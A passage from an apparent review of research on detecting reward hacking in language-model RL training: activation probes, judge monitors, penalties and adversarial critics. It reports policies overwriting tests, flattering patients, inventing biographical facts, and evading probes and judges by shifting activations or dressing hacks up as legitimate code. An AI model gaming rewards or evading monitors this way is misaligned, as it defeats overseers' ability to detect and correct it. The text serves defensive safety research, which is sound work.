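The agent's explanations were also less reliable than its onset dates. In the HealthBench tone run, it identified the planted feature as padding with commentary, when it was actually a warm closing remark. In an exploratory test with another model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

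All the planted biases left visible patterns in the text, and a policy could defeat the agent with an exploit that varies its wording. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar weakness in a detector for hacking by coding agents. Comparing ten transcripts at once raised its macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.63, but its scores on hacks that depend on the meaning of the code stayed between 0 and 0.4.

### Reading the policy's activations

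A policy's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may reveal an exploit that isn't visible in its responses. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for such evidence in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained the models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the function that runs the tests.

They first wrote pairs of sentences on everyday subjects that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence defines a "shortcut" direction:

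$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-})$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two sentences in pair $i$, and $N = 60$. A response's shortcut score is the dot product of its activations with $d$.

The average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate during training. It stayed level in control runs where the models could not change the tests, which is some evidence against false alarms. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest response 97.0% of the time (the area under the curve, or AUC). Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of only 51% to 57%, close to chance. But overwriting the tests is a blatant exploit, and the experiment does not show whether a polished wrong answer would also score highly.

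Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied models that learned reward hacking through fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They trained their detector on the activations of a benign model and a model fine-tuned entirely on reward-hacking examples, then tested it on models fine-tuned only partly on such examples. According to Gupta and Joshi, such detectors can flag hacking learned through fine-tuning, but a policy that discovers its own exploit during reinforcement learning is a harder test.

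Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to warn of hacking before it becomes common. They trained models on programming problems whose incomplete tests had three loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model being trained the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how an incorrect one could pass. Two other models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Because the solutions never changed, a rising score reflected a change in the trained model.

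In the main run, the share of programs that passed the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while hacking rose to about 65%. Before sustained hacking began, the policy became better first at recognising correct solutions, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and finally at describing exploits. Checkpoints with high scores but little visible hacking tended to hack heavily later. Some directions in the activations tracked these abilities, and removing those directions reduced hacking.

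A high score shows what the policy can do, which may differ from what it is doing. When Beigi and colleagues switched to an accurate reward, hacking subsided but the scores stayed high, so an alarm based on the scores would have kept going off. When they brought back the faulty tests, hacking quickly returned, which suggests that the alarm would still have been useful. The method still needs some labels, since they used the full tests to choose the solutions. The scores could also be misleading if the policy answered the questions dishonestly.

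### When the detector's verdict enters the reward

A detector that only raises an alarm leaves the exploit in place. The obvious next step is to penalise every response it flags, but the policy then trains against the detector as well as the judge. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied the consequences with Qwen3-4B in three settings:

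- **Programming:** the policy can overwrite the tests.
- **Medical chat:** the policy earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess.
- **Biographies:** the policy can raise its score by inventing details.

They ran every experiment ten times. For programming, they compared a language-model judge with an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the policy's activations. They set thresholds for each to flag about 5% of honest responses on validation data. When they penalised flagged responses, most runs still ended in hacking.

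Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as real ones or better, even with the same or lower accuracy. A policy can learn to evade a real monitor, but it can't lower the catch rate of one that errs at random. For example, code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and passing the test, honestly or by overwriting it, earns another 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks and the penalty is 3 points, a hack earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 1.05 = 1.55, or 1.25 after false alarms on 10% of attempts. Honest work therefore earns more, but only while the monitor catches more than 75% of hacks.

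The policies evaded the probe in two stages. They first made more use of hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Later, their activations changed so that the probe scored the same text lower than it would have using the starting model's activations. The policies evaded the judge by making hacks look legitimate. Without a monitor, 5% of hacks had a block of explanation after the code and 5% printed labelled test cases. With the judge, those shares were 29% and 21%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors, so no single trick explains the evasion.

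The skill also transferred to other judges. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the training judge and by 30% to 34% for three judges the policy had not trained against. A second judge kept out of training may therefore also miss much of the hacking.

The table shows how the result changed with the way Wong and colleagues used the monitor.

| Use of the monitor in the programming runs | Outcome |
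|---|---|
| Small or infrequent penalties | The policy hacked despite the penalties, with no need to evade the monitor. |
| Larger or more frequent penalties | Fewer runs hacked, but policies changed their activations more to evade the probe. |
| Double-weight penalty in proportion to the monitor's score | 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers. |
| Dropping responses that the probe flags | Activations did not shift, but hacks that the probe missed still spread. |
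| Dropping responses that the judge flags | No benefit over a penalty |
| Probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs | No hacking when the researchers repeated those three runs. With new seeds, hacking was rare but activations shifted. |
| More capable judge | Less hacking, and the policy solved 19.4% of test problems instead of 12.7%. |

The judges had scored about equally well before training, so their initial accuracy did not predict which would hold up best. Liu's experiments with reasoning and non-reasoning judges led to the same conclusion. Letting the judge reason first helped one model but hurt another.

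Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, hacking occurred in all ten runs on the hard problems but in only six of ten on the easy ones, and it began about 70 steps later on average on the easy problems. The same calculation helps explain this. At the starting success rate of 20% on hard problems, a monitor would have to catch 90% of hacks for honest work to earn more reward than hacking. At 49% on easy problems, it would have to catch only 61%.

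Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons in the other two settings. They lowered the alarm threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and dropped the responses that a probe flagged instead of penalising them.

| Setting and monitor | Ordinary penalty | Improved design (change in hacking, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
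| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

The probe did poorly on biographies because it caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention eliminated hacking without lowering performance, although they report no performance loss for the improved judge in medical chat. They tested only one small model, and their loopholes were easier to define than most real exploits.

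### Whether to penalise flagged responses

The case for penalties is that an exploit spreads when the optimiser rewards it, and a warning alone does not stop this. Wu and Tang's results support this. They calculated how many standard deviations each response's shortcut score was above its group's average, and subtracted a multiple of that number from the reward. (The paper says the activations come from the last token of the prompt, but they presumably come from the response, since prompt activations would be the same for every response in a group.) According to Gupta and Joshi, another version of this penalty cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, while the share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Removing the shortcut direction while the model wrote its responses cut hacking only to 72.3%.

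Stopping the run instead would have left Phi-4-mini without a useful policy. But even with the penalty, about a quarter of its responses were hacks. Because the penalty compares responses within a group, it can't distinguish a group of hacks from a group of honest answers.

The argument for keeping the detector out of training is that penalizing what it flags can destroy the evidence it relies on. Once a policy learns to avoid being flagged, a lack of flags may mean either that hacking has stopped or that it has become harder to detect. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties based on a model's written reasoning failed to stop hacking and made the reasoning less revealing. They also worry that policies that learn to change their activations may defeat other tools that read activations.

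A detector used only to decide when to stop training puts much less pressure on the model to evade it. It influences one decision per run, whereas each of Wong's programming runs used about 102,000 responses, and the monitor could affect the reward for every one. Whether to penalise flagged responses also depends on what other evidence a team has. A team that runs occasional labelled audits can do so, because the audits will show whether hacking has declined. If a team without audits uses its only detector as a penalty, it can no longer tell. Holding back a second detector helps only if it works differently from the first, because evasion transferred between judges.

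### Critics that train alongside the policy

A policy can learn to evade a fixed detector. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a critic together with the policy. The critic reads each response and identifies one specific possible fault, such as a false claim or a test case that the program would fail. An outside validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

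The aim is a response that satisfies every requirement, which is the same as satisfying the one it is most likely to fail. The training problem is therefore

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(x, y, c)]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_c$ the critic, $y$ the response to prompt $x$, and $c$ the requirement that the critic names. $R$ is 1 if the response meets that requirement and 0 if it does not. A good critic saves the validator from checking everything.

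Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies, using a program called FactScore to check claims against Wikipedia. The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

| Training signal | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
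| FactScore checks every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| FactScore checks the critic's claims | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The policy trained with the critic did slightly better than the one trained with FactScore checking every claim, and it needed less than a fifth as many validator calls. It also wrote more correct facts than the starting model, so it did not raise its score simply by writing less. In four-sentence biographies, training against the reward model lowered the share of correct facts from 69.6% to 65.4%.

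FactScore supplied both the training verdicts and the final scores, so an exploit of FactScore would look like an improvement. The method also replaces labels with a validator that must be trustworthy, such as an encyclopedia search or a program run on a test case. The method would be harder to apply to essays, where the critic could flag problems with tone or relevance but no external check could confirm them. If the validator were another language model, the policy and the critic could both learn to exploit it.

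### The signals side by side

| Signal | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-internalisation gap** | Rubrics and the policy's token probabilities | The point where a policy stops improving under a weak judge | Faults in the rubric, and exploits that appear with or without it |
| **Judge disagreement** | Judges whose errors differ | Exploits of one judge's quirks | Errors that the judges share |
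| **Stress tests** | Rewriting that preserves meaning, and labels to set the threshold | Scores that depend on format | Most false claims, flattery and invented citations |
| **Log-reading agent** | Responses and scores from the whole run | Phrases and structures that spread during training | Exploits without a visible pattern. *False-alarm rate unknown.* |
| **Questions about fixed solutions** | A set of solutions with known verdicts | The ability to exploit a grader, before hacking is common | The difference between being able to hack and doing so |
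| **Activation detectors** | Access to activations, and examples of the behaviour | Overwritten tests, in the experiments so far | Exploits unlike the examples, and policies that learn to shift their activations |
| **Trained critic** | A trustworthy outside validator | Specific faults that the validator can confirm | Faults that the validator cannot check, and exploits of the validator |
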